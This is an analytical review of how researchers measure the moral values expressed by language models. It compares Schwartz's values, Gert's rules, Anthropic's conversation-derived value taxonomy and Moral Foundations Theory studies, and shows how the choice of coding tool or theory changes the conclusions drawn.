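Chen and colleagues tested their MoVa prompt, which asks for all the labels at once, on three collections coded for these values. On 503 arguments from the United States, GPT-4o-mini had an average F1 of 0.44, better than a BERT classifier trained on such arguments. On short social scenarios, where the coder must decide whether a text supports a value, opposes it or is unrelated to it, DeepSeek-V3 was right 64% of the time. The third collection, the closest to chatbot answers, consists of language models' responses to adversarial questions. The prompt was 87% accurate on the part of this collection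 least like the rival classifiers' training data. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, so this result can't be compared with the 0.44 on arguments.

Some disagreements with the human labels are hard to count as errors. One argument for banning homeschooling is that it denies children life skills and contact with their peers. The annotators labeled this argument as tradition and the model didn't, but leaving the label off seems at least as reasonable.

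The circle can help a researcher judge how serious a mistake is. MoVa labeled a questionnaire item about being curious and trying to understand things as both self-direction and stimulation. Those two values are neighbours on the circle, so the theory predicts some overlap. Confusing stimulation with tradition would be much worse, but F1 penalizes both mistakes equally. Reporting which values a coder confuses is therefore useful.

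The main difficulty with using Schwartz's values on chatbot text is that the aims in an answer often belong to the user. If someone asks how to win a promotion, any helpful answer will refer heavily to achievement. A better question would make two aims conflict, such as a promotion that requires moving away from a sick parent, so the coder can record which aim the advice favours.

### Gert's ten rules

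Gert's common morality consists of ten rules meant to prevent harm. Five forbid killing, causing pain, disabling people, and depriving them of freedom or pleasure. The other five concern trust and forbid deceiving, cheating, breaking promises, breaking the law, and neglecting one's duty.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) introduced MoralChoice, a set of scenarios that each offer two actions, and tested 28 models on it. The right choice is obvious in 687 scenarios, such as whether a driver should slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate, and ambiguous in another 680, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. (These add up to 1,367, although the paper gives the total as 1,767.) Labels on each action show which of Gert's rules it breaks.

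For the hospital clerk, a coder would therefore label the two options rather than the words of the answer. Going to the reporter may break a promise of confidentiality and neglect a duty to the employer, while staying silent may cause patients pain. Over many such cases, the researcher learns which rules a model will advise people to break and which other rules it puts first. That pattern is closer to a value the model holds than a count of its moral words is.

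Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini which of ten rules an action broke. Its F1 for each rule ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 in the obvious scenarios and from 0.48 to 0.95 in the ambiguous ones. DeepSeek-V3 did somewhat worse, at 0.38 to 0.74 and 0.33 to 0.82. The ambiguity is about what to do, and both actions in a dilemma tend to break some rule. F1 is usually higher when a label is more common, which may explain why GPT-4o-mini did better on the ambiguous scenarios.

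An act can break a rule without being wrong. In one scenario, a doctor amputates part of a patient's body to save the patient's life, against the patient's wishes, and both the model and the annotators recorded that this causes pain. In another, someone who promised to look after a grandfather's dog turns out to be allergic and finds it a new home. The annotators considered this a failure of duty, but the model didn't. Finding the dog a new home could also be seen as breaking the promise, or as the best way to keep it.

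The rules mostly forbid things, so they give a coder little to record when a chatbot recommends generosity or praises courage. No rule covers an unequal division of money between people who have agreed to nothing, or the case of the man with the frozen chicken. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) attaches a value to each rule, with "loyalty" for keeping promises and "fairness" for not cheating, including sexually. Someone can keep a promise to a rival of their own group, so these labels shouldn't be combined with those for the foundations of the same name.

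### Values extracted from Claude's conversations

To reduce bias, Chen and colleagues excluded from MoVa any list derived from model-written text. The best-known such list comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make subjective judgments. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet name the values in Claude's replies, using one to four words for each. They counted any normative consideration that seemed to guide a reply, even if the reply only implied it. When a user asked for shorter product titles, for example, the labels were helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence.

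This produced 3,307 different values, which a program grouped as follows:

1. It turned each value's name into a vector and put names with nearby vectors into the same neighbourhood.
2. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, proposed broader categories for each neighbourhood and merged the duplicates.
3. The program assigned each value to the category that fitted best, then rewrote the category's name and description to suit its contents.
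4. It repeated the process on the categories themselves.

The result was 266 categories, then 26, then five. The researchers decided in advance to have five top categories, and they edited unclear names and descriptions by hand.

| Category | Share of all value mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, technical excellence |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Clarity, critical thinking |
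| Social | 21.4% | Family bonds, peace, social equity |
| Protective | 13.9% | Security, human rights |
| Personal | 11.1% | Autonomy, artistic expression, pleasure |

Huang and colleagues didn't match their values to the moral foundations, but a rough estimate from the table is that between half and two thirds of the mentions fall outside them. Practical and epistemic values make up 53.6% of the mentions, and most of them don't fit any foundation, though a coder could label some, such as compliance with rules, as authority. Many personal values don't fit either, and including that whole category would raise the figure to 64.7%.

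The five most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Professionalism, clarity and thoroughness fall outside the foundations. In the product-title example, helpfulness just means doing the task, though it sounds like care. A coder who filed it under care would make the model look much more compassionate than its answers are.

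### How the labelling model shapes the categories

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude, as the labeller, may be inclined to find helpfulness in Claude's replies because its training emphasizes helpfulness. The results also depend on the labeller's instructions. The main prompt included places where the assistant endorsed the user's values and helped the user achieve them. A second prompt included only values that the assistant explicitly stated, and excluded routine politeness and professionalism. With this prompt, intellectual honesty (2.6%) and harm prevention (0.9%) became prominent. The two profiles give very different pictures of Claude, though neither is wrong.

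The labeller's prompts also make it harder to compare Claude with users. The labeller found values in 98.6% of Claude's replies and 45.1% of users' messages, but it could infer Claude's values from behaviour, whereas for privacy reasons it could count a user's value only if the user stated it.

In a sample of 80 conversations, human reviewers accepted the value labels for Claude in 98.8% of the cases they checked. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they were judging labels Claude had already proposed. Huang and colleagues didn't measure whether two reviewers would agree. The reviewers also had trouble with text written on request. For example, if Claude composes a prayer for a user, it is debatable whether "religious devotion" is Claude's value.

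*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash apply the list to models' explanations in moral debates, but warns that the list comes from a single model family. Using another company's model as the labeller only partly removes the dependence on Claude, because Gemini can't choose a value that Claude never supplied. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) asks seven models where a value belongs in a hierarchy and uses their votes as evidence for the final decision. This reduces the influence of any one model's quirks but doesn't correct errors that the models share.

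The grouping step has a separate weakness, because it relies on similar names. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested whether similar descriptions indicate values that go together in a model. They trained copies of four open-weight models to follow one value each, then measured how the training changed each copy's adherence to other values:

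effect = (new adherence − old adherence) / (1 − old adherence)

When training makes a model follow a value more often, the effect is the share of the remaining gap to 100% that the training closed. For example, if a model followed honesty in 60% of conflicts and training on kindness raised this to 80%, the effect is 0.5. The similarity of two values' descriptions hardly predicted these effects (a correlation of 0.05), but the similarity of the models' internal activity when applying the values predicted them much better (0.45).

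Liu and colleagues then used internal activity to regroup the 266 categories into four groups, which they call attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. Training effects were more similar within these groups than within random groups of the same sizes, by 2.61 standard deviations, compared with 0.95 for the original grouping. They chose their method because it suits this task, and Claude wasn't among the models they trained. Still, a heading such as "social values" appears to be a better guide to what the words mean than to which values a model acquires together.

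### Dimensions derived from model language

*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups values by how they vary between models. Ye and colleagues adapted an old idea from personality research, that a language has words for all the important differences between people. They used a model called Kaleido to identify the values in a large collection of model-written text, then removed near-duplicates, which left 123. They wrote one advice-seeking question for each value and asked 33 models all the questions under each of 21 different instructions. They treated each pairing of a model with an instruction as one "subject", and each of the 693 subjects had a score on every value.

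Principal component analysis, which finds sets of scores that rise and fall together, produced five dimensions: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Equity, empathy and teamwork had the highest loadings on social responsibility, between 0.87 and 0.89. A coder using the foundations would probably put these under fairness, care and loyalty, but in this data their scores largely rose and fell together.

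The instructions given to the models cast doubt on the dimensions. Twenty of the 21 instructions told the model to answer as an assistant with a certain desire, such as having an exciting life or obeying all rules, and 19 of these desires came from Schwartz's theory. The analysis was likely to find adventure and order opposed, because models will favour adventure when told to seek excitement and order when told to obey. The risk-taking dimension correlated at 0.58 with Schwartz's stimulation, −0.72 with conformity and −0.78 with security, which is close to the conflict in his theory between change and conservation. The dimension may therefore describe the instructions more than the models. Using only the neutral instruction would avoid this problem but leave 33 subjects, which is far too few for 123 values.

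Rationality is the most interesting of the five because it did not correlate above 0.47 with any of Schwartz's values. It has only four values (objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic and neutrality), but it fits the large share of epistemic values in Claude's conversations.

Ye and colleagues report that their system fits the data better than Schwartz's. Its comparative fit index was 0.68, against 0.23 for Schwartz's ten values and 0.56 for four broader groups of them. But all three are far below the usual minimum of 0.95, and the new system did slightly worse on RMSEA, where lower is better (0.12, against 0.11 and 0.10).

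### Comparison with people, coverage and stability

Schwartz's list is the best of these for comparing models with people, because survey researchers have used it around the world. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts respondents to the World Values Survey into five types by their scores on the ten values. The largest type (37.1% of respondents) scores high on stimulation and self-direction, and another (14.4%) scores high on power. A researcher can ask which type a model resembles instead of comparing it with a national average that may describe few people. The comparison is safest if the model answers the same survey, since coding the advice it writes measures something different.

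Chen and colleagues' collection includes a questionnaire for each of its other three theories but none for Gert's rules. Researchers can still get a human baseline by giving people the same scenarios they give models. A baseline is harder to get for a list taken only from model text, because the categories may not fit what people write. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) deals with this by building its 60 value clusters from explanations written by both people and models.

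Lists built from text have the widest coverage, but the advantage is easy to exaggerate. In a test on 512 real conversations, Ye and colleagues found at least six of their 123 values in every conversation, while Schwartz's ten values covered 93% of the conversations. But the average conversation received 47.6 of the 123 labels. A labeller that applies so many labels would find something in almost any text, and a profile that includes 39% of all the values is little help in identifying what matters in the answer. Wide coverage also doesn't make a list neutral. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) notes that lists built from data can reproduce the cultural and social biases in it.

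In *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues expanded Schwartz's list from ten values to 19 and kept its circular arrangement. Many of the new values are subdivisions of old ones, so a researcher can often merge them to compare old and new results.

Anthropic's list has been less stable. For *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), its researchers merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339 and had Claude mark whether each appeared in 309,815 new conversations. They replaced the five categories with four axes based on which values occur together: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution. The axes capture only 15% of the variation between conversations. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* adds that depth and brevity aren't true opposites,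 nor are candor and execution, because both values in each pair could appear in the same conversation.

The new study can compare the three models it covers. Opus 4.7, for instance, was 0.24 standard deviations more cautious than the average conversation. The study can't show whether Claude has become more cautious since 2025, because the categories, the labelling model and the mix of languages all changed. It also couldn't find values that appeared only in newer models, because its list still came from the 2025 conversations. To measure a trend, researchers would have to label the old and new conversations with the same labelling model and the same list, and allow it to add values for both sets.

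## What moral foundations studies have found about language models

Most studies that apply Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) to language models report that care and fairness rank near the top and loyalty at or near the bottom. Many researchers read this as a liberal profile. Loyalty ranks low under several methods, but people rank the same test items in much the same way, and individual answers are less stable than the averages suggest.

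### The first studies

In *Moral Mimicry*, Gabriel Simmons (2022) assigned models a liberal or conservative identity and scored their answers with moral foundations dictionaries. The models' moral vocabulary shifted to suit the identity. Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues (2023) gave models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and found that prompts could also change their questionnaire scores. Researchers who report a model's moral profile should therefore describe the prompt that produced it.

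Models also differed when nobody assigned them an identity. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which BERT and similar models mostly stressed norms associated with conservative views in their MFQ answers. Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both the MFQ and the Moral Foundations Vignettes. According to Oliver and colleagues, the two sets of scores did not correlate, so a model could endorse a principle in the abstract and then judge violations of it mildly.

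### How wrong models find each kind of act

Kirgis tested 21 models: six from OpenAI, four each from Anthropic and Google, three from Meta, and two each from DeepSeek and xAI. The newest included GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model rated the vignettes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). For models whose rating probabilities were available, Kirgis averaged the three most likely ratings, weighted by probability. For example, a model with a 60% probability of answering 3, 30% of answering 2 and 10% of answering 4 scores 2.8. For the other models, Kirgis averaged ten answers.

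Kirgis then subtracted people's average ratings, taken from a US sample published in 2015, from the models' ratings. Models and people ranked the foundations in roughly the same order. On average, though, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less bad. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially with OpenAI's models. In their comments, xAI's models used less care and fairness language than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

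In Kirgis's comparison, the larger and more capable models from almost every company were further from the human average. They gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. By contrast, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites the study by Abdulhai and colleagues as evidence that larger models match people's moral and political values more closely. Both findings could be true of the models tested, since Abdulhai and colleagues used an earlier generation. Kirgis's comparison can't separate the effect of capability from that of newer training methods, because companies changed both at once.

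Oliver and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V3. On the same scale, the models gave fairness violations an average of 2.86 and loyalty violations 1.50. The paper's discussion lists liberty as the lowest, which contradicts its results. All six models rated violations of the individualizing foundations as worse than violations of the binding ones, by between 0.53 points for Grok 3 and 0.93 for Claude.

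Oliver and colleagues had no human comparison group, so the low score for loyalty is easy to misread. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) list human ratings for 42 of the vignettes, six for each kind of violation, with care divided into physical harm and hurt feelings. They also asked five models which of two acts was worse. The table compares the average human rating with the ranking obtained by averaging GPT-5.2's choices over all the comparisons.

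| Kind of violation | Average human rating | Place in the human order | Place in GPT-5.2's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care (physical) | 3.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Sanctity | 3.13 | 2 | 2 |
| Care (emotional) | 3.00 | 3 | 5 |
| Fairness | 2.97 | 4 | 4 |
| Liberty | 2.65 | 5 | 3 |
| Authority | 2.50 | 6 | 6 |
| Loyalty | 2.10 | 7 | 7 |

A model that only reproduced how severely people judge these acts would rank loyalty last. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the foundations in the same order as GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast also put physical care first and loyalty last, while Llama 4 had no consistent order. GPT-5.2 differs from people mainly in ranking liberty higher and hurt feelings lower. Four of the six liberty vignettes are about a man controlling his wife, fiancée or girlfriend, so liberty's high rank is weak evidence about a model's views on taxes or regulation.

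Models seem to exaggerate the human pattern. The gap between fairness and loyalty was 1.36 points in the model ratings that Oliver and colleagues collected, against 0.87 for people in the table, though the two figures come from different selections of vignettes. This may simply be because models use more of the scale than an average of many people does, rating serious acts as worse and mild acts as less bad. That could explain Kirgis's results on care, fairness, authority and loyalty. It can't explain the result on sanctity, because people rate sanctity violations among the worst acts and the models still rated them less severely than people did. The sanctity result is therefore better evidence than the loyalty result that models and people differ in their values.

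### How stable the answers are

Oliver and colleagues also measured how well the ratings repeated from one run to the next. Their measure, the intraclass correlation, is roughly

repeatability = (variation between vignettes) / (variation between vignettes + variation between runs)

The average over the six models was 0.82 for sanctity, 0.76 for fairness, 0.64 for care, 0.45 for liberty, 0.44 for authority and 0.39 for loyalty. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached only 0.05 on loyalty.

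Repeatability could be lower for loyalty even if models waver no more about it, because repeatability also depends on how much the ratings differ between vignettes. For example, the run-to-run variance might be 0.2 for every foundation. If a model finds some sanctity violations appalling and others trivial, the variance between those vignettes might be 0.9, which gives a repeatability of 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. If it finds all the loyalty violations fairly mild, the variance between them might be 0.13, which gives 0.13/0.33, or 0.39. Each run also presented the vignettes in a different order within one conversation, so earlier ratings may have influenced later ones.

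Wasson and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether a model has a ranking at all. They sorted the vignettes into six groups of similar severity, paired each kind of violation with every other kind in its group, and presented each pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each option. A set fits a ranking if its majority choices never form a circle, such as physical care being worse than liberty, liberty worse than sanctity, and sanctity worse than physical care.

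Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting one. Only eight sets still fitted when every choice had to be at least 90% probable, and six of those were GPT-5.2's. Swapping the order of the two vignettes changed the ranking, or changed how the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 cases. With one group of vignettes, Grok's choices ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second mildest in the other.

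A success rate of 60% is far above chance, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of 21 choices fit a ranking. A model can also fail because a near-tie of 51% to 49% breaks an otherwise clear ranking. The sensitivity to order is a more serious problem, because the order in which two options appear has no moral significance.

Averaging can hide this sensitivity. In the invented example below, each figure is the probability that a model picks the first-named violation as worse.

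| Comparison | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care or authority | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Authority or loyalty | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Care or loyalty | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

The choices form a cycle in both orders, yet the averages give a clear ranking of care, authority and loyalty. Similarly, in the real data, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok each had a clear averaged ranking that matched none of the model's 12 separate sets. Averaging the two orders is still a reasonable way to cancel a bias towards whichever option comes first, so the averaged ranking in the earlier table isn't meaningless. But it describes a tendency over many questions, and the answer to any one question may contradict it.

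Wasson and colleagues had to switch off the models' reasoning to get the probabilities, and they left out Claude because it doesn't provide them. Models that reason before answering may be more consistent.

Questionnaires have a similar weakness. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the MFQ's answer options, 17 models kept an average of 58% of their answers, ranging from 40% for Llama 3.1 8B to 72% for Llama 3.1 70B. Even a one-point shift on the six-point scale counted as a change. Some of the instability was ordinary randomness, since Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only 67% of its answers when the researchers replaced a colon with a question mark, compared with 62% after the reversal.

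### Newer models and other languages

The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave the MFQ to both, along with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Gemini 2.5 models, DeepSeek V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Kimi K2. Each model answered it five times in English and five times in Chinese in April 2026. Like earlier models, they generally scored higher on fairness and care than on loyalty, authority and purity, though DeepSeek scored relatively high on authority and purity.

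Models gave no valid answer to 27% of the loyalty items and 22% of the purity items, even after up to five attempts. There are six loyalty items, so a typical loyalty score was missing one or two answers. One item is about pride in the history of one's country, and a model may decline to answer it because it has no country. Shao and colleagues averaged the remaining answers, so two models' loyalty scores can be based on different questions.

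Chinese prompts tended to raise the scores for purity, loyalty and authority and lower the score for fairness. *One Model, Many Morals* reports that MFQ profiles also changed across six languages, and it treats them as a supplementary check rather than direct evidence of a model's values. That caution seems right, because in tests by Shao and colleagues the MFQ was also the most sensitive of seven questionnaires to a change in the instructions. However, they tried the second wording two months later, and the companies may have updated their models in between.

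Researchers sometimes ask a model to answer as a person from a particular country. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with the MFQ-2 and two small models. Llama 3.1 8B's answers differed too little between countries, especially on authority and loyalty, where people differ the most. Mistral 7B's answers varied more but were consistently offset from the human ones.

### Scores and advice

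Questionnaire scores would be more useful if they predicted the advice a model gives users. Jung and colleagues asked models for advice on 227 everyday dilemmas, each linked to one foundation, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the advice favoured the action that upholds the foundation. The results below are averages over 16 models.

| Foundation | Dilemmas | Advice that upheld the foundation |
|---|---|---|
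| Fairness | 43 | 65% |
| Care | 37 | 56% |
| Purity | 44 | 51% |
| Loyalty | 43 | 37% |
| Authority | 60 | 28% |

The order resembles the usual profile, even though the models were giving advice rather than ratings. But the dilemmas weren't equally difficult, and ambiguous advice counted as not upholding the foundation. The authority dilemmas came from Reddit forums, where people who complain about a boss or a parent may often have good reason to resist them.

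Some of the labels are debatable too. In one dilemma, a family dog has seriously injured a child, and the owner must decide whether to put it down. Sparing the dog counted against care, although concern for the dog is also care. In another, advice to confront a friend who refuses to shower counted as support for purity, although a coder could just as well label it honesty.

A model's MFQ score for a foundation was a poor guide to its advice. For all five foundations, the correlation between the two across models was weakly positive or negative. With 16 models, a correlation must be about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so this test could have missed a moderate link. The questionnaires agreed with one another as expected. For example, models that scored high on authority also tended to score high on benevolent sexism (a correlation of 0.43), the view that women are pure and need men's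 protection. These results suggest that a model's answers to one questionnaire predict its answers to another better than they predict its advice.

### Why loyalty scores so low

Kirgis suggests that training for honesty may explain the low loyalty ratings, since loyalty often conflicts with honesty. The six loyalty vignettes used by Wasson and colleagues allow a rough check of this hypothesis. The number after each vignette is the human rating.

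- The US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (2.8).
- A former US general says publicly that he would never buy an American product (2.5).
- An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year (2.0).
- A coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team (1.9).
- A coach celebrates with the opposing players who have just won (1.8).
- A mayor says that the neighbouring town is much better (1.6).

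The general, the employee and the mayor may be speaking frankly, but by keeping quiet each could have stayed loyal without being dishonest. The ambassador's joke has little to do with honesty, and the bake sale and the celebration involve no statement. Honesty could therefore explain perhaps half of these cases. It's at least as likely that models, like people, treat most of them as doing little harm.

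In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, models deciding whether to report wrongdoing chose to report it over 90% of the time on average. They judged reporting to be right about as often, but predicted that people would report only about half the time. Loyalty language appeared mostly with decisions not to report. The models evidently treat loyalty as a human motive but give it little weight in their own decisions. These results don't separate honesty from other motives for reporting, because the decisions to report tended to come with language about fairness and authority.

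Researchers also disagree about which choice is loyal. In one dilemma used by Jung and colleagues, an employee's underperforming coworker is holding back the team. They coded reporting the coworker as the loyal choice, presumably because it helps the team, so advice to report would count as loyal in their study. In the other study, loyalty language was associated with staying silent.

A direct test of the honesty explanation would vary honesty and loyalty separately. A mayor could praise the neighbouring town sincerely or insincerely, and so could a visitor with no ties to either town. The mayor's wrongness rating minus the visitor's would measure the extra wrongness the model assigns to disloyalty. If honesty training explains the model's leniency toward disloyalty, this difference should be small when both speakers are sincere and larger when both are lying. If it is small in both cases,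 the model gives little weight to loyalty to a town.

### Are the foundations inside the network?

Yu and colleagues looked for the foundations in the internal activity of 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. These were seven models, each before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A network represents a text as a long list of numbers at each of its layers. For each foundation, the researchers used about 200 vignettes to find a direction in this space:

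direction = (average activity for the foundation's vignettes) − (average activity for the comparison vignettes)

They then tested each direction on Reddit comments that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven models tested before assistant training, and for all five foundations, comments about a foundation lay further along its direction than comments without moral content. The models had therefore picked up these distinctions just by learning to predict text. The effect of assistant training varied between models. For example, it made the care direction clearer in Llama 3.1 8B but weakened all five directions in Qwen2.5 7B.

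The separation was modest. In the models without assistant training, the median AUC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, and guessing would score 0.5. These figures come from the layer that separated the comments best, which biases them upward.

The intervention experiments are stronger evidence. Yu and colleagues added a multiple of a direction to a model's activity while it answered the MFQ-2:

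new activity = old activity + strength × direction

In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose or fell roughly in proportion to the strength. The models' stated political views also shifted, in line with the link between binding foundations and conservatism in humans. The directions therefore causally influence the answers, at least on questionnaires.

However, the foundations weren't arranged according to MFT's individualizing and binding sets. Loyalty and authority were very close together in all 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity was apart from the rest in 12. So in most models, the foundations formed three groups: care; fairness, loyalty and authority; and sanctity.

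Yu and colleagues also take the separate directions as support for MFT's several foundations over the harm-based account. This goes too far, because a network that can tell a text about a disobedient employee from one about incest has learned to distinguish moral topics, which is consistent with the harm-based account. Researchers would have to suppress the network's representation of harm to test that account inside it, then check whether its output still condemns acts that violate sanctity.

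### Is the profile liberal?

Some direct evidence supports the liberal reading. At the end of each run, Oliver and colleagues asked the models to describe their own politics and religion. Coders classified 21 of the 30 political answers as progressive and 24 of the 30 religious ones as secular humanist. The researchers had just told the models that their ratings revealed coherent moral patterns, which may have encouraged tidy descriptions. Kirgis's comparison with the US sample also supports the liberal reading, especially for authority and sanctity, to which liberals tend to give less weight.

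Average scores for sanctity can hide large differences between acts. When they had to choose the worse of two acts, GPT-5.2 and Gemini on average judged sanctity violations worse than unfair acts. In the ratings that Oliver and colleagues collected, Grok 3 averaged 2.58 for sanctity, but its most common rating was 4, the maximum, so it must have rated some of the other acts very low. The sanctity vignettes range from a morgue employee eating pizza off a dead body to a gay man in a bar offering sex to anyone who buys him a drink. A model may rate the second act as harmless because its training discourages prejudice against gay people, and still rate mistreating the dead as seriously wrong.

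Differences between the models' scores also fit poorly on a single scale from liberal to conservative. On such a scale, the models strictest about care should also be strict about fairness and lenient about the binding foundations. Kirgis found that care scores correlated with authority and sanctity scores instead of fairness scores. Kirgis suspects this comes from every company's efforts to prevent toxic outputs. With only 21 models, many of them closely related, the correlations are a rough guide at best. A separate analysis of the same ratings found one contrast that looks political, between models that stress sanctity and models that stress fairness and liberty, but differences over loyalty accounted for more of the variation.

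General severity may explain part of the pattern, because some models judge everything more harshly than others. In the study by Oliver and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 averaged 2.69 across all vignettes and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 2.10. These two models were at opposite ends of the dimension that accounted for 69% of the differences between the models' profiles. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) also found one dominant dimension when 50 models answered 45 psychological questionnaires, though that dimension need not be severity. Severity can't fully explain Kirgis's correlations, because it should have made care and fairness rise and fall together too.

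Subtracting a model's overall average from its score for each foundation removes the effect of how severely it rates violations in general, which can change how models compare. DeepSeek V3 seems much more concerned with sanctity than Gemini in their raw ratings of sanctity violations (2.92 and 2.36), but their scores are nearly equal after the subtraction (0.23 and 0.26).

To find out whether a model's profile is liberal, a researcher would need to apply the same subtraction to people and compare the model with American liberals and conservatives separately on each vignette. The average American represents neither group well. For example, a model that condemns a controlling husband more than either group does would differ from the average without being closer to liberals.

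## How conclusions change when the same answers are recoded

A model's reported moral profile depends on which theory supplies the categories and which tool applies them, such as a dictionary, a classifier or a prompt. Changing either can alter the conclusion even when the model's answers stay the same.

### One theory, six tools

The best evidence about tools comes from political text rather than model output. Stecker and Hopp (2025), in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, scored 810 party manifestos from 29 countries for the five moral foundations. The manifestos were written in English, Spanish, German or Dutch, and the main comparison used English translations of those not already in English.

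They applied six tools: the MFD, MFD 2.0 and eMFD dictionaries, the MoralBERT classifier, and two embedding methods. One embedding method, DDR, compares averaged word vectors. The other, CCR, compares each manifesto sentence with whole sentences from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) for virtues and from the Moral Foundations Vignettes for vices.

Stecker and Hopp measured agreement between tools with Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of texts:

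tau = (share of pairs that both tools rank the same way) − (share they rank in opposite ways)

Two tools that rank 80% of the pairs the same way have a tau of 0.6, and unrelated tools have a tau of about 0. The average tau was close to 0 for most pairs of tools. The clear exception was the MFD and MFD 2.0, which share much of their vocabulary. The eMFD also works by looking up words, but its scores were unrelated to those of the other two dictionaries. The average manifesto has about 1,200 sentences, so random errors in single sentences should largely cancel out, which suggests that the tools probably disagree because they measure different things.

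The scoring methods also gave different results for how the foundations relate to one another. With DDR, scores for different foundations correlated at between 0.6 and 0.9, so a manifesto that scored high on care tended to score high on the other foundations too. With the MFD and MFD 2.0, the scores hardly correlated.

To test whether this affects conclusions, Stecker and Hopp adapted an earlier study of ideology and moral language. For 92 manifestos, they had expert ratings of the party on a scale from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. With the eMFD and DDR, a party's position mostly didn't predict its moral language. With the MFD it predicted three of the five virtue scores, and with CCR it predicted two. Depending on the tool, a researcher could have rejected Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) or reported partial support for it.

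Few results held when the tool changed. Four of the six tools linked ideology to the language of fairness and loyalty virtues, but the direction of the link differed between tools. Traditionalist parties used less fairness-virtue language according to the word-count dictionaries but more according to CCR.

With only 92 manifestos, a correlation must reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant, so a link that appears with one tool and not another may be due to chance. Significant results in opposite directions are harder to attribute to chance. CCR's reference sentences may partly explain them. For example, a manifesto sentence about new laws could score as similar to the MFQ's item on fair lawmaking even if it has nothing to do with fairness.

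Translation also changed the scores. Stecker and Hopp scored each manifesto in its original language with a translated tool, then compared the result with the English tool's score for the English version. CCR was fairly consistent, with a tau of around 0.6 in most cases. For the MFD, tau ranged from 0 to just above 0.5. Researchers who score a model's Spanish and German answers with translated word lists could easily mistake the effects of translation for differences in values.

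Stecker and Hopp advise researchers to justify their choice of tool, recheck older findings with newer methods, and validate a tool again in each language. They also recommend choosing tools by how well their scores predict an outcome of interest, such as whether a message persuades people. This advice doesn't look self-serving, because the eMFD was Hopp's own project and did no better than its rivals in this comparison. For a language model, the obvious outcome to predict is the advice it gives in new cases.

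The comparison left out prompted language models because they cost more, their training is opaque and their output varies. These models may agree better with one another, though partly because they make the same mistakes.

### One answer under three theories

Suppose a user has borrowed money from his brother and can't both repay it on time and pay the rent. A model gives this advice:

> Your brother helped you out, and he will be short of money if you pay him late. But your children could lose their home, so the rent should come first.

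The table shows the answer coded under MFT, morality-as-cooperation (MAC) and the frame based on dyadic morality. The ratings in the last three rows run from 0 to 3 and are one coder's plausible choices.

| | The debt to the brother | The children's need |
|---|---|---|
| Role in the advice | Overridden | Decisive |
| MFT label | Fairness | Care |
| MAC label | Reciprocity | Family |
| Dyadic frame: patient | "he" | "your children" |
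| Damage | 1 | 2 |
| Intention | 1 | 1 |
| Vulnerability | 1 | 3 |

All three codings are correct by their own rules, but one suggests that the model puts care before fairness, another that it puts family before reciprocity, and the third that it puts the more vulnerable person first.

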